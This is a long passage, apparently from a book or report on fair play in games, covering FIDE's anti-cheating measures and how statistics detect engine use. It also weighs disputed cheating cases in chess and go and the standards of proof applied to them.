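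The majority thought a cart would neither change the essence of golf nor give Martin an advantage. It considered shot-making the essence of the game, and pointed out that the Tour itself allowed carts on its senior circuit and in the early stages of its qualifying tournament. On advantage, it relied on the trial judge's findings that walking the course took about five hours but used only about 500 calories, and that Martin was more tired with a cart than his rivals were on foot.

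Justice Antonin Scalia, who dissented with Justice Clarence Thomas, argued that a court can't sort the rules of a game into essential and dispensable ones, because they are all arbitrary. Bernard Suits's account of games as unnecessary obstacles gives Scalia some support, since carrying the ball to the hole would be easier than hitting it there with a stick. But the objection is much stronger against judges than against organisers, who can decide for themselves what their event is meant to test. The PGA Tour could have made endurance part of professional golf, but it weakened its case by waiving the walking rule whenever this was convenient and then telling a court that the rule was essential.

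An engine fails Stevens's first test because, if every player had one, over-the-board chess would become a fast version of correspondence chess. The aids that blind players use pass easily. FIDE has long had special rules for them, including an appendix in its 2012 *Draft Laws of Chess*. A blind player may feel the position on a second board with pegged pieces, and may have an assistant who makes the player's moves on the opponent's board and calls out the replies. The assistant has no part in choosing the moves.

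Medical electronics are harder to rule on. A hearing aid is an electronic device that can receive sound, and a glucose monitor may send its readings to a phone. The arbiter can approve such devices, perhaps with an official holding the phone. A player who needs one should get written approval before the event, because an opponent who first notices it during the game is likely to complain.

Crafts can raise the same problem. Suppose a weaver with bad knees fits a motor that lifts the lengthwise threads but still throws the shuttle by hand. If the label promises buyers only that a person controlled every pass of the shuttle, the motor seems acceptable, but if it promises that human effort alone worked the loom, using the motor breaks that promise. A guild has to decide which promise it is making before it can give the weaver a fair answer.

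### Searches and scanners

FIDE scales its precautions to the importance of the event. FIDE's *Fair Play Protection Measures* (2024) sets out three levels.

| Level | Events | Staff | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | World events, major continental championships, prize funds above €100,000, all-play-all events with an average rating of 2650 or more (2450 for women) | One fair-play specialist for every 50 players, or every 100 at some events, with no other official role | Scanning booth, secure storage for devices, regular venue checks, random and post-game checks |
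| Increased | National championships, events where players can qualify for master titles, prize funds of €15,000 or more, all-play-all events with an average of 2500 or more (2300 for women) | At least one specialist; FIDE recommends one for every 100 players | Separate or monitored toilets and refreshment areas, and random checks where reasonable |
| Standard | All other rated events, and national youth championships | One person in charge, who may have another job | At least one detection measure; random checks encouraged |

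Maximum protection takes a lot of people. FIDE's staffing table lists ten people, half of them local volunteers, for a world event with 500 players. A small club can meet the equipment requirement for standard protection cheaply, because it needs only one item from FIDE's list of devices, which ranges from thermal cameras and walk-through metal detectors to magnets and signal-detection apps.

In the initial phase, FIDE has made the requirements in the table mandatory only for its world events and events it helps to fund, and it encourages other organisers to adopt them as early as possible. In an earlier version, edited in 2020, FIDE described compliance as mandatory and told all organisers to confirm it when they applied to hold a tournament. The narrower rule may be more realistic, since a weekend tournament in a school hall was unlikely to have a scanner.

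Under Article 11, the arbiter may have a player's clothes, bags or body inspected, but only in private and by someone of the same gender. A mixed event therefore needs at least one man and one woman who can carry out inspections. A player who refuses inspection faces the arbiter's general penalties, which range from a warning to expulsion from the event.

Nair (2025), in *FIDE World Cup 2025*, described how maximum protection worked in Goa. A team of nine officials began sweeping the hall nearly two hours before play. Players walked through a detector frame, and the officials also had equipment that picks up Bluetooth or Wi-Fi transmissions and equipment that finds the semiconductors in a device even when it is off. The officials counted visits to the toilet and searched players at random after their games.

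M. S. Gopakumar, who led the team, put more trust in watching people. He told Nair that he had caught cheats at Indian tournaments because their posture at the board looked wrong to him over several rounds. An experienced official may well notice such things, but players sit oddly for many reasons, so posture is little more than a reason to search someone.

The official broadcasts in Goa ran 15 minutes behind the games, so anyone trying to help from outside saw an old position. If the players average three minutes a move, they have made about five more moves between them by then, and the engine's advice is mostly useless. Someone in the hall could still send out the live position, so the organisers also controlled spectators' phones. Visitors could bring them in only during the first admission period, from 2.40 to 3.10 pm, and had to leave them outside after that.

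For the title match in Geneva, FIDE requires the players to arrive ten minutes early for a security check. The chief arbiter should be able to see into their rest area, and a player can leave the venue during a game only with permission and accompanied by an arbiter. Breaking these rules can bring a fine of up to $10,000, which is five percent of the $200,000 a player normally gets for winning one game. The fine alone would hardly deter a determined cheat, although the Fair Play Regulations also apply. FIDE has also combined the posts of deputy chief arbiter and fair-play officer for the match, which seems inconsistent with its own rule that fair-play staff at such events hold no other role. This may not matter much with only two players to watch.

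### Cameras and supervisors online

Online organisers can't search players, so they ask them to show their rooms. FIDE may require a camera, a shared screen and sometimes a microphone. If a player's connection drops or the camera goes off, FIDE doesn't assume cheating, but officials can still penalise the player. This compromise is sensible because home internet connections often fail, and players who could switch off the camera without penalty would have little reason to leave it on.

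A camera shows only part of a room, so organisers can add a second one or put a trusted person beside the player. The Chinese Weiqi Association, which governs Go in China, required a supervisor for every player when the pandemic moved its professional championship online in 2022.

FIDE's fair-play commission has jurisdiction over online chess only in official FIDE competitions, although FIDE may monitor private events with prize money or top players. Commercial sites therefore enforce their own rules in nearly all online chess.

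### Four proven cases in Go

In January 2020 a Go player used outside help at a professional qualifying tournament in Seoul. *Eastern District Court Sentences Baduk Player to 1 Year Imprisonment*, by the Asia Economy reporter Lee, reports that he secretly sent pictures of the board to an accomplice, who ran the position through a Go program and sent back the next moves. A search for electronics before the game might have stopped them, but a delayed broadcast would not have, because the player was sending the live position himself.

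The Seoul Eastern District Court treated this as a crime, and its judge noted that the two had planned it together and that key evidence had later been disposed of. Lee reports a sentence of one year in prison with two years' probation and 120 hours of community service, which in Korea normally means the prison term is suspended. Park, in *Go player cheated using AI*, mentions only the year in prison. Neither names the player or reports a sentence for the accomplice. The court could punish the player, who was not yet a professional and so had no career for a Go association to suspend.

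Kim Eun-ji was 13 and Korea's youngest professional when she beat Lee Yeong-ku, a member of the national team, in an online game in September 2020. Lee raised the suspicion that an AI had helped her, and she admitted it. The Korea Baduk Association suspended her for one year. Park reports that it punished her under older rules on ethics and outside advice. Those rules were broad enough to cover AI help but set no fixed penalty. The association then wrote a specific rule against AI help, with penalties from a three-year suspension to a permanent ban, and gave itself the power to suspend a player for 30 days as an emergency measure.

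Global Times reported that the Chinese Weiqi Association found Liu Ruizhi had used an AI program in the first round of the Chinese professional championship in March 2022, and that his supervisors had failed in their duties. The association awarded the game to his opponent and banned him until 15 March 2023. It could announce the penalty on the day of the game because the competition rules already set a one-year ban for this offence. The weakness was in the supervision. Supervisors do little to prevent cheating if they know the player or can't recognise a Go program on a screen.

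Referees caught Qin Siyue with a phone and an AI program in the playing hall at the Chinese team championship in December 2024, during a routine check in the ninth round, according to Global Times' *Chinese Go player Qin Siyue banned for 8 years for AI cheating* (2025). Match footage and witnesses confirmed that she had hidden the phone in the venue early that morning. Scanning players at the door can't find a phone that is already inside, which is a good reason to sweep the hall just before play and guard it from then on. The association banned her for eight years and, as Sixth Tone reported, revoked her professional rank and annulled her results.

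Under a possession rule like FIDE's, Qin would have lost the game just for having the phone. The association needed the footage and the witnesses to justify a punishment that could end her career. An organiser who wants the power to impose long bans should therefore keep recordings of the hall, at least until the complaint period ends.

The Chinese association's penalty rose from one year in Liu's case to eight in Qin's. Qin's offence was more serious, because she had hidden the phone in advance and tried to conceal the facts when officials questioned her. It is hard to tell from four cases whether longer bans deter anyone, particularly as nobody knows how many players have cheated without being caught. More frequent checks may do more good than longer bans, because a player who expects to get away with cheating has little reason to care how long the ban is.

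## Detecting machine help from the moves

Searches miss some phones, and online organisers can't search anyone, so federations and chess sites also look for signs of an engine in the moves. The obvious measure is move matching, the share of a player's moves that match an engine's first choice. On its own it can badly mislead, because some good moves are easy to find. If there is only one sensible way to recapture a queen, a beginner will find it too, and someone whose games are full of such positions will have a high match rate without playing especially well.

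Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, allows for this by estimating how likely a fair player of a given strength is to choose each move in each position. FIDE currently approves only his method. It was already the only approved method before the 2024 revision of the Fair Play Regulations, according to FIDE's *Table of Changes* (2024).

### Turning engine scores into probabilities

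Regan and Haworth set out the core of the model in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (2011). They ran Rybka 3, then a leading engine, on more than 6,000 tournament games, which took six to eight hours of processor time per game. For each position, the engine scored the legal moves in units of a pawn, skipping those more than four pawns worse than the best. They left out the first eight moves of every game, repeated positions, and positions where one side was more than three pawns ahead.

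Players give away more when one side already has an advantage, so Regan and Haworth shrink differences in score as the advantage grows, using the logarithm of one plus the advantage. Slipping from a level position to half a pawn down counts as 0.41, but slipping from three pawns up to two and a half counts as 0.13.

Call the best move number 0, and let δ_i be the adjusted gap between it and move i. The model first gives each move a weight:

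y_i = exp(−(δ_i / s)^c)

The best move has a weight of 1, and worse moves have smaller weights. The weights then determine the probabilities:

p_i = p_0^(1/y_i), where all the probabilities add up to 1

A move as good as the best therefore gets the same probability, and a move with a weight of one third gets the best move's probability cubed. The parameter s is the player's sensitivity, or how small a difference in value the player can perceive, so a player with a lower s notices smaller differences. The parameter c is consistency, or how reliably the player avoids moves that look worse. Regan and Haworth chose values for each rating level so that the model's players picked the best move, the second-best and so on about as often as real players did. For games played in 2006–2009, they got s = 0.080 and c = 0.513 at a rating of 2700, and s = 0.168 and c = 0.436 at 1600.

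Suppose a level position has three legal moves, the second a tenth of a pawn worse than the best and the third half a pawn worse. With those values, the 2700 player chooses them with probabilities of about 67, 31 and 2 percent, and the 1600 player with probabilities of about 59, 31 and 10 percent. Both players choose the second move equally often, but the weaker player is five times as likely to choose the third.

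Adding up the best move's probability over all the positions gives the expected number of matches. Regan and Haworth projected a match rate of 56.2 percent for players rated 2700, and the actual rate was 56.3 percent. For players rated 1600, the projection was 44.0 percent and the actual rate was 42.9 percent. Only about 13 percentage points separate an elite grandmaster from an ordinary club player, so a few dozen moves are weak evidence of who chose them. The percentages also come from one engine at one search depth, so they shouldn't be compared with a match rate from today's Stockfish.

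### From the projection to a z-score

FIDE's version of the method compares the player with the projection on three tests. Move matching counts agreements with the engine's first choice. The test of equal-top-value moves also counts moves that the engine rates as highly as its first choice, because the order in which an engine lists tied moves is partly accidental. The average scaled difference measures how much value the player lost per move, after the adjustment for advantage, so it also reflects the size of the player's mistakes.

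Each test produces a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations between the player's result and what one would expect of a fair player with the same rating. Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, write out the calculation for move matching:

z = (matches − Σr) / √(Σ r(1 − r))

Here r is the probability that a fair player finds the engine's first choice in a given position, and Σ is the sum over all positions.

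In a simplified example, a fair player has an independent 50 percent chance of matching the machine's move in each of 250 positions, perhaps nine or ten games' worth. The expected number of matches is 125 and the standard deviation is √(250 × 0.25), or 7.9. A player with 155 matches has z = 30/7.9 = 3.8. With 165 matches, z is 5.1.

Real positions vary in difficulty, which changes the result. If half of the 250 positions were easy, with a 90 percent chance of a match, and half were hard, with a 10 percent chance, the expected number of matches would still be 125, but the standard deviation would fall to 4.7. The same 155 matches would then give z = 6.3. An investigator who knows only the player's overall match rate can't tell these cases apart.

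FIDE combines the three z-scores into one, but the Regulations don't give the formula. An accused player's expert should ask for it, because someone who finds the engine's first choice does well on all three tests, so three high scores are not three separate pieces of evidence. Suppose each z-score is 3. If the tests were independent, the combined score would be 5.2, which a fair player reaches about once in ten million performances. If they were perfectly correlated, it would be 3, which a fair player reaches about once in 740.

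### FIDE's thresholds

FIDE sets higher thresholds for games played in person than for online games. The table converts these thresholds into matches in the simplified example and gives the share of fair performances that would reach each threshold if z-scores follow the normal bell curve.

| Z-score | Matches needed out of 250 | Fair performances that reach it | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.50 | 145 | 1 in 161 | Support for other evidence |
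| 4.25 | 159 | 1 in 93,500 | Enough alone for online games |
| 5.00 | 165 | 1 in 3.5 million | Enough alone for over-the-board games |

"Enough alone" means that FIDE presumes the player cheated, and the player then has to rebut the presumption.

The lowest threshold, a z-score of 2.50, would be nearly useless without other evidence. In a tournament with 160 honest players, one will reach it on average. An honest player who enters 50 tournaments has about a 27 percent chance of reaching it at least once, so an accuser who searches a player's whole career will often find such a score. But if an arbiter has caught a player in the toilet with a phone, a score of 2.50 in the same tournament strengthens the case considerably, because few honest players would have both. The other evidence has to be separate from the moves. An opponent's feeling that the moves were too good is based on the same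 moves as the z-score, so using both would count the moves twice.

### Why the base rate matters

The odds that someone cheated depend on how rarely a fair performance would reach their score, on the base rate (the share of all performances in which someone cheats), and on how many cheats the test catches. So if one fair performance in 93,500 would reach a score, the odds of guilt aren't necessarily 93,500 to 1.

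Suppose a federation tests ten million performances and 1 percent of them involve cheating. If all 100,000 cheating performances cross the 4.25 threshold, and about 106 of the 9.9 million fair ones cross it by chance, the odds that a flagged player is guilty are about 940 to 1. If only a tenth of the cheating performances cross it, the odds fall to 94 to 1. If cheating is also ten times rarer, they fall to about 9 to 1, and roughly one flagged player in ten is innocent.

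FIDE puts the odds that a player at its online threshold cheated at about 1,000 to 1, "considering the observed rate of cheating in online chess", but doesn't state that rate. A rate of 1 percent would produce roughly those odds if every cheat crossed the threshold, as would a rate of 10 percent if only a tenth did. For over-the-board chess, FIDE claims similar odds at a threshold of 5.00, which would imply cheating in about one performance in 3,500 if every cheat crossed it.

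The number of tests matters too. Among a million fair performances, about 11 will exceed 4.25, and each will look extraordinary when examined alone. A federation that screens everybody should expect such cases and look for other evidence before treating any of them as proven.

### Honest players with high scores

The model compares a player with others of the same rating, and ratings can be badly out of date. FIDE (2026) reported that one player gained 297 points on the September 2026 rating list. Young players who improve quickly often play well above their published rating for months, as do players who return from a long break during which they kept studying.

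Regan and Haworth's table gives a projected rate of matching the engine's moves of 48.2 percent for a player rated 2100 and 52.3 percent for one rated 2400. A junior who has reached 2400 strength but is still rated 2100 will therefore match the engine about ten more times than expected in 250 positions, which gives a z-score of 1.3 from honest play. The chance that this junior's z-score crosses 4.25 by luck is about one in 640, compared with one in 93,500 for a player whose rating is accurate.

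Testing more games makes the problem worse, because luck tends to even out over a longer run but a rating that is too low distorts every game in the same direction. Over 1,000 positions, the junior's average z-score would be 2.6, and the chance of crossing 4.25 would be about one in 20. An investigator should recalculate the score using the best estimate of the player's current strength. If the new score is below the threshold, the case rested mostly on an outdated rating.

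FIDE treats a complaint as manifestly unfounded if it rests only on the "unsupported assumption" that someone is playing too well for their rating. The z-score is also based on someone playing better than their rating predicts, but the model measures the gap and calculates how often chance would produce one that large. These figures help only if the rating is about right.

Honest players have also learned from engines. They memorise engine analysis of the openings, so an investigator who drops only the first eight moves, as Regan and Haworth did, may still count a dozen moves that the player prepared at home. Years of study with an engine may also make a player's own choices more like an engine's. The games Regan and Haworth used to fit their method end in 2009, and anyone who judged today's players against those figures would overestimate how surprising some of their moves are. An organisation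 that uses the method has to keep refitting it to recent games.

The model also treats each move as an independent choice. Regan and Haworth acknowledge that real players carry out plans over several moves, so one good idea can produce a string of matches, and results vary more than the formula allows. If the true standard deviation were 20 percent larger than the calculated one, a fair player would reach a nominal z-score of 4.25 about once in 5,000 performances. Their 2011 work had matched only the averages at each rating and left the spread as the next task. Thresholds this extreme are safe only if somebody has checked the spread against a very large number of games by honest players.

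At nearly every rating level, real players matched the engine slightly less often than the model projected, by as much as 1.5 percentage points at 1900. This error favoured the players because it would lower an honest player's z-score.

### Help on a few moves, and a newer test

A player who takes help on only a few moves changes the totals so little that the change is easily lost in ordinary variation. The help may still decide games, since *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) cites evidence that sparse help can affect results out of proportion to the number of moves. No threshold solves this problem, because one low enough to catch occasional help would also catch many honest players who had a good week.

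Turk and Polson argue that Regan's method discards useful information by adding up the matches. Two players can have the same total even if one finds the easy moves and misses the hard ones while the other shows a stranger pattern. They instead track the difficulty of the positions and the quality of the moves through the game, and measure whether changes in one tend to come before changes in the other.

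They also object that officials who recalculate a z-score after every round give an honest player many chances to exceed the threshold. Their test instead keeps a running total that starts at 1. After each game, it multiplies the total by a factor that depends on how unusual the game would be for an honest player. The factor is about 4.45 for a game in the most unusual 1 percent and 0.64 for a typical one. For honest players the factors average no more than 1, so their total has at most a 1 percent chance of ever reaching 100, however often officials check it.

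Turk and Polson tried this on simulated matches of up to 60 games, with 400 matches for each level of help. The test flagged none of the honest matches, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.75 percent. It caught 98 percent of the players with blatant help, typically after 14 games, 46 percent of those with moderate help, and almost none of those with subtle help. It could barely separate honest from assisted play using a single game. Given one game of each, it would rank the assisted game as more suspicious 71 percent of the time when the help was blatant and 53 percent when it was subtle. Guessing would give 50 percent.

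A 1 percent chance of flagging an honest player is far too high for a federation that monitors thousands of people. By the paper's formula, lowering the risk to the level of FIDE's online threshold would raise the number of games needed to catch blatant help from about 15 to about 37, or roughly four tournaments.

The simulation also favours the new test. In it, an assisted player's good moves come one turn after the difficult positions, and the test measures this delay. A real cheat would want help on the difficult move itself. A player whose accuracy rises on the same turn as the difficulty produces an average signal of zero under Turk and Polson's equations, just as an honest player does. The test is promising and might still detect other patterns, but it is not a substitute for Regan's method until somebody tries it on games from confirmed cheats. The running total looks more useful for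 now, because officials could use it with other measures of play, including ones built on Regan's model.

### Detection in go

Go engines are just as strong, but there was less research on detecting their use when Egri-Nagy and Törmänen (2020) proposed a measure in *Derived Metrics for the Game of Go*. They use an engine that estimates the final score, and define the effect of a move as the estimate after it minus the estimate before it. A player whose moves lose very little on average, from the opening onwards, is playing at a level that few people reach.

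They prefer the score to the estimated chance of winning because a mistake's effect on that chance depends so much on when it is made. A mistake that loses one point might lower a player's chance of winning by 5 percentage points early in the game and by 50 near the end.

They wanted to judge a single game without the player's history, so that a site could examine a newly opened account. This is somewhat more realistic in go than in chess because go games are longer. The four games they used to compare engines ran from 188 to 325 positions, or roughly 90 to 160 moves per player. They combined the average effect with signs that strong players already look for. One is a nearly constant delay before every move, whether the move is obvious or hard, while a cheat consults the program. Another is a series of moves that look wrong to a strong player but are correct according to the engine. A third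 is giving away points once a win is almost certain, because many go engines then ignore the margin of victory.

A professional player applied these signs to four online games and concluded that three probably involved cheating. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen say they had no hard evidence in any of the games, so their study can't establish an error rate. In Kim Eun-ji's case, the proof came from her admission.

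The evidence from style has also grown weaker as people learn from the programs. Go engines once played in a way that looked plainly unlike human play, but human players have since adopted many of their techniques. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen also note that chess researchers found historic games that an engine-matching test would classify as cheating even though no cheating could have happened. Before adopting a test, any federation can easily run it on games played before strong engines existed. If the test classifies those games as cheating, its threshold is too low.

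### What Chess.com publishes

Online sites judge far more games than FIDE and disclose much less about their methods. The World Economic Forum's *Here's how AI is upholding integrity in chess* quotes Chess.com as saying its system is built around a statistical model of how likely a person is to match an engine's top choices. The site's own guide, *Cheating And Fair Play On Chess.com*, adds that the system uses more than 100 factors and that Chess.com keeps the details secret so cheats can't learn from them. A Harvard statistician reviewed the algorithms in 2016, and the US chess federation endorsed the system in 2020 after its own experts examined it.

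Chess.com closed about 314,000 accounts for breaches of fair play in the first three months of 2025, or about 105,000 a month. About 85 percent of closures happen without human review, but a panel decides cases involving titled players. Monthly closures rose to 152,000 in January 2026 (*Fair Play Update*, 2026) and 163,856 in May (*Ratings, Prizes, And More This Month At Chess.com*, 2026), then fell to 148,623 in June (*Bears, Bullet, Brilliant*, 2026). These totals include players who lost on purpose to lower their ratings, so not every closure involved an engine.

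The share of players whose accounts are closed has risen as well. In 2025, Chess.com was closing the accounts of about 0.3 percent of its monthly active users, as TarjeiJS reported in *100,000 Accounts Closed Per Month As Chess.com Eyes New Anti-Cheating Measures*. In January 2026, it closed 0.52 percent. The closures alone don't show whether more players are cheating or the site is catching more of those who do.

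Because a site checks so many games, it must either require stronger statistical evidence from each game than a federation does or use other kinds of evidence. Chess.com analyses about 20 million games a day, or 40 million performances by individual players. If it applied FIDE's online threshold to each performance separately, it would flag about 430 honest ones a day.

*Cheating And Fair Play On Chess.com* says the site's rate of false positives is "intentional", because a standard of evidence high enough to avoid nearly all of them would let tens of thousands of cheats continue. The site doesn't publish the rate, but it reports that it received about 28,000 appeals in those three months of 2025 and granted 0.2 percent, or about 56. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because fewer than one in ten of the closed accounts appealed, the company judged the appeals itself, and an honest player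 with a casual account may have given up.

The figures for Titled Tuesday, a regular online prize event for titled players, are more informative. TarjeiJS, in *Fair Play Team Estimates Cheating Rate In Titled Tuesday*, reports that Chess.com compared the number of unusually strong performances with the number expected by chance. It estimated that in nearly every event, fewer than 2 percent of entrants cheated. Over the year to March 2024, 674 players exceeded expectations at least once. Chess.com eventually closed the accounts of 3.6 percent of them for cheating in the event, compared with 0.7 percent of the 3,666 players who never exceeded expectations.

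Those percentages come to about 24 players in the first group and 26 in the second. An official who accused everyone with an unusually strong result would have been wrong about most of them, at least by the site's verdicts, and would have missed about half of the players the site eventually caught.

Since September 2025, Chess.com has required players in prize events to use Proctor, a program that shows staff the view from two cameras, the player's screen and the other programs running on the computer. Korley (2025), in *Proctor Eliminates Most Cheating in Prize Events*, reports that account closures in these events fell by half. Staff closed six accounts because of what they saw through Proctor, mostly for impersonation or getting help from someone nearby, and in all six cases the video made statistical evidence unnecessary. Korley works for Chess.com, and the figures would not include cheats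 missed by both the cameras and the statistics. But suspiciously strong results that need long investigation have also nearly disappeared from these events, as one would expect if the cameras were preventing engine use.

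## Judging a suspected case

A high z-score or a phone hidden in a toilet gives a federation a reason to investigate, but somebody still has to decide whether the player cheated. A mistake can end an honest player's career or leave a cheat in the tournament. At FIDE, the Fair Play Commission investigates and brings the case, and the Ethics and Disciplinary Commission judges it.

### From complaint to appeal

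Anyone with a FIDE identity number can complain, but only in writing, on a set form. They must list every ground they have at the time, and if they wait until the tournament is over, they must explain why. During an event, the complaint goes to the chief fair-play officer, or to the chief arbiter if there isn't one. That official must warn the complainant about the penalty for a manifestly unfounded accusation. The Fair Play Commission can also open a case on its own initiative. Everyone involved must keep the matter confidential until the investigation ends.

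The commission may appoint an investigatory panel of up to three of its members. The panel looks at physical evidence, what witnesses saw and the statistics, and it can ask grandmasters for an opinion on the moves. If all its members agree that nobody cheated, or that there is too little evidence, the panel dismisses the complaint. If even one member disagrees, the panel writes a report with a proposed sanction, and the accused player must have had written notice and a chance to reply. The commission then votes, and the case goes to the Ethics and Disciplinary Commission only if a simple majority is in favour.

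Three members of the ethics commission hear the case, and either side can appeal to the commission's appeal chamber. After that, a player has 21 days to appeal to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), which hears final appeals in most international sports. The penalty stays in force in the meantime unless CAS orders otherwise, according to FIDE's *Sergey Karjakin’s appeal dismissed* (2022), so a player with a short ban may have served most of it before winning.

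The grandmaster Kirill Shevchenko went through both stages at FIDE. ChessBase's *FIDE announces final decision on Shevchenko's case* (2025) reports that he kept going to the same toilet cubicle during the 2024 Spanish Team Championship, and that officials later found mobile phones they linked to him. FIDE's *Alleged cheating at the Spanish Team Championship* (2025) records that the first chamber found him guilty on 15 March 2025. Shevchenko appealed, and so did the Fair Play Commission, which disputed some of the findings and the sanction. FIDE announced that his appeal had failed and the commission's had succeeded, and he received a three-year ban and lost his grandmaster title. A player who appeals therefore risks a heavier penalty if the commission appeals too.

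FIDE leaves most cases from small tournaments to national federations, unless they involve a titled player or affect the award of a title. A federation's ban applies only in its own country, but the federation can ask FIDE to adopt a ban of at least 12 months. Complaints must come within five years of an over-the-board event or one year of an online event.

### How sure the judges must be

In most civil cases, a court decides on the balance of probabilities, so a claim succeeds if it is more likely true than not. A criminal court convicts only on proof beyond reasonable doubt. Sports tribunals use a standard between these, called "comfortable satisfaction", and generally require stronger evidence for a more serious charge. Supporters of this standard usually argue that the criminal one would let too many cheats go, because a sports body can't search homes or compel outsiders to testify. They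 also argue that a ban is too damaging to impose just because guilt is more likely than not.

FIDE equates comfortable satisfaction in chess with 99 to 99.9 percent confidence that the player cheated. Tribunals rarely put a number on this standard, and FIDE's is surprisingly high for one that is supposed to be weaker than the criminal standard. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally to mean that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, his maxim would justify a conviction at about 91 percent confidence.

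FIDE's figure makes more sense as a safety margin. The odds attached to a z-score allow for luck but not for an outdated rating or a badly fitted model, so the true probability may be well below the calculated 99.9 percent. It would be a mistake to demand the same figure when the evidence is mostly a phone in a toilet cubicle, because nobody can calculate a probability from such evidence. The judges then have to give their reasons for finding the innocent explanations unconvincing.

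### The presumption of cheating

Under article 1.5 of FIDE's Fair Play Regulations, a z-score above the threshold is enough for FIDE to presume that a player cheated, once the Fair Play Commission brings proceedings. The player must then show their innocence. The article doesn't specify how convincing the rebuttal must be, and the Regulations leave the general rules on proof to the ethics code. FIDE handles such cases through a separate fast-track procedure.

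There is a good practical case for the rule. A player who cheats at home may leave no evidence except the moves, so a tribunal that required a device as proof could hardly ever convict anyone online. Players also know things that investigators don't, such as which moves they had prepared and how much they have studied since their last rated event. Anti-doping bodies have long used a similar rule, under which athletes have to answer for a banned substance in their sample. Under article 1.5, the commission can also drop the case if its first look suggests a talented junior with an old rating.

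The comparison with doping is limited, though, because a laboratory can detect a substance in the body and test a second sample, while a z-score shows only that somebody played surprisingly well. An honest player may be unable to prove that nobody helped, since notebooks, training files and camera footage don't rule out a hidden earpiece.

An outdated rating can also greatly change the odds of guilt. Over 250 positions, a junior who plays 300 points above their published rating is about 146 times as likely to cross the online threshold by luck as an accurately rated player. All else being equal, that cuts FIDE's odds of guilt from about 1,000 to 1 to about 7 to 1. The probability of guilt is then roughly 87 percent, well short of FIDE's own standard, but under article 1.5 the junior has to make this argument.

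The junior may also have to pay for a statistician, because each party bears its own costs, and few young players can afford one. It would be fairer if the commission treated the presumption as a reason to demand an explanation, and convicted on statistics alone only after showing that it had used a realistic current rating, left out prepared moves and tested the method on honest players of the same kind.

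FIDE can also find that someone cheated online when the statistics aren't strong enough on their own, if video, expert opinion or other circumstances suggest it. This is sensible when the extra evidence is independent of the moves, as video is. A grandmaster's opinion of the moves is mostly based on the same evidence as the statistics.

### Pein's objection to the commission's powers

In *Malcolm Pein on Unfair Play* (2025), Pein, a chess journalist and organiser, objects to the power FIDE gave the Fair Play Commission over arbiters after the 2022 Olympiad in Chennai, and to how the commission's officials used it. He says its chairman threatened to report him for chatting with an old friend over coffee in a corridor outside the playing hall. He also says that experienced chief arbiters have complained to FIDE, and that 13 established organisers have written that the cost and aggravation discourage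 them from holding tournaments. He does not discuss article 1.5.

Pein also reprints a letter from Nigel Povah, who manages England's senior teams, about the world senior team championships in Prague. Officials there searched two players for about 30 minutes after a 15-move draw. Povah also heard second-hand that they "in effect" strip-searched a woman who had won her first four games. An anonymous arbiter adds that the rules barred hearing aids. According to an editor's note, this was at the 2024 event.

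Pein argues that FIDE events have seen hardly any cheating, but strict checks might be the reason, so this is his weakest argument. He is also not neutral, and at different points he proposes merging the commission with the arbiters' body, confining it to technological threats and dissolving it. But he accepts delayed broadcasts and professional checks, and his complaint that some checks are disproportionate is fair. A half-hour search after a short draw is unlikely to find much, and it uses up goodwill that the organisers need when they ask players to report real suspicions.

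His complaint also bears on the presumption. The same commission that directs the searches also investigates suspects, brings the charge and can appeal the verdict. Giving one body all these powers is tolerable only because different people judge the case. According to Pein, FIDE had removed the chairman by April 2025 but left the commission's functions unchanged.

### Carlo Metta: cleared on appeal

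The organisers of a European online team league in go banned Carlo Metta, an Italian 4-dan (a strong amateur rank), in 2018 because his moves resembled those of Leela, a free go program. In one game, 98 percent of his moves between moves 50 and 150 were among Leela's top three choices. *Decision*, a forum discussion by Uberdude, dfan and Fairbairn, records his successful appeal. The appeal body reversed the ban because it did not think the offence had been proved beyond reasonable doubt.

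The 98 percent figure is strong evidence of cheating only if honest players score much lower. Metta made about 50 moves in that stretch, so he matched the program on roughly 49. Suppose an honest player of his strength picks one of the program's top three moves 80 percent of the time, independently at each turn. The chance of 49 or more matches is then about one in 5,000, but it rises to about one in 30 if the rate is 90 percent. The case therefore depended on a comparison group, and the published announcement gave no details of one.

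The contributor Uberdude, a British 4-dan, ran his own comparison and found that Metta had beaten stronger opponents in the same league with moves that were only about as similar to Leela's as is fairly normal. The league had apparently convicted Metta on the single game. If so, it had picked the most suspicious result and ignored the games that suggested Metta hadn't cheated.

Some strong players thought Metta was guilty for other reasons. He had been a 3-dan for about six years before reaching 4-dan in 2017, then suddenly got results more typical of a 6-dan, and his later results in person were weaker. One player, posting as Lukan, pointed out that the appeal decision contained nothing about innocence. Uberdude replied that two wins against 6-dans were not so amazing if Metta had really become a 5-dan, and that the stress of the case could explain the weaker results. The arguments for his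 guilt were worth considering, but the league had not based its ban on them, and an appeal body shouldn't uphold a conviction on grounds that the accused never had to answer.

The appeal body used the criminal standard of proof, which is stricter in principle than FIDE's standard of "comfortable satisfaction". This probably made no difference, because a similarity score without a proper comparison group shouldn't meet FIDE's standard either.

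### Li Xuanhao: no evidence found

In December 2022 the Chinese Go professional Li Xuanhao beat Shin Jin-seo, then the world's strongest player, in the semi-final of the Chunlan Cup, an international tournament. Another leading Chinese professional, Yang Dingxin, publicly accused Li of using an AI program and challenged him to a long match without access to outside signals. The Chinese Weiqi Association investigated and found no evidence of cheating.

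The match would have settled very little. Li could have won the earlier games honestly and still lost to Yang, who was one of the best players in the world, or cheated in them and still won the match. A challenge like this also makes an accused player prove innocence by results, which even article 1.5 doesn't require.

A finding of no evidence is the right way to close such a case, but it can leave a player under suspicion for years, because a clever cheat might also leave no evidence. Associations can reduce the damage by publishing what they checked: the video, the supervisors' reports, the devices in the room, and the player's moves compared with those of other top professionals. Readers can then judge how thorough the investigation was.

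### Hans Niemann: a lawsuit and a settlement

Magnus Carlsen lost to the American grandmaster Hans Niemann at the Sinquefield Cup in St Louis in September 2022 and withdrew from the tournament the next day. Niemann admitted to cheating online at the ages of 12 and 16, but denied ever cheating over the board. Carlsen later said publicly that he believed Niemann had cheated more, and more recently, than he had admitted.

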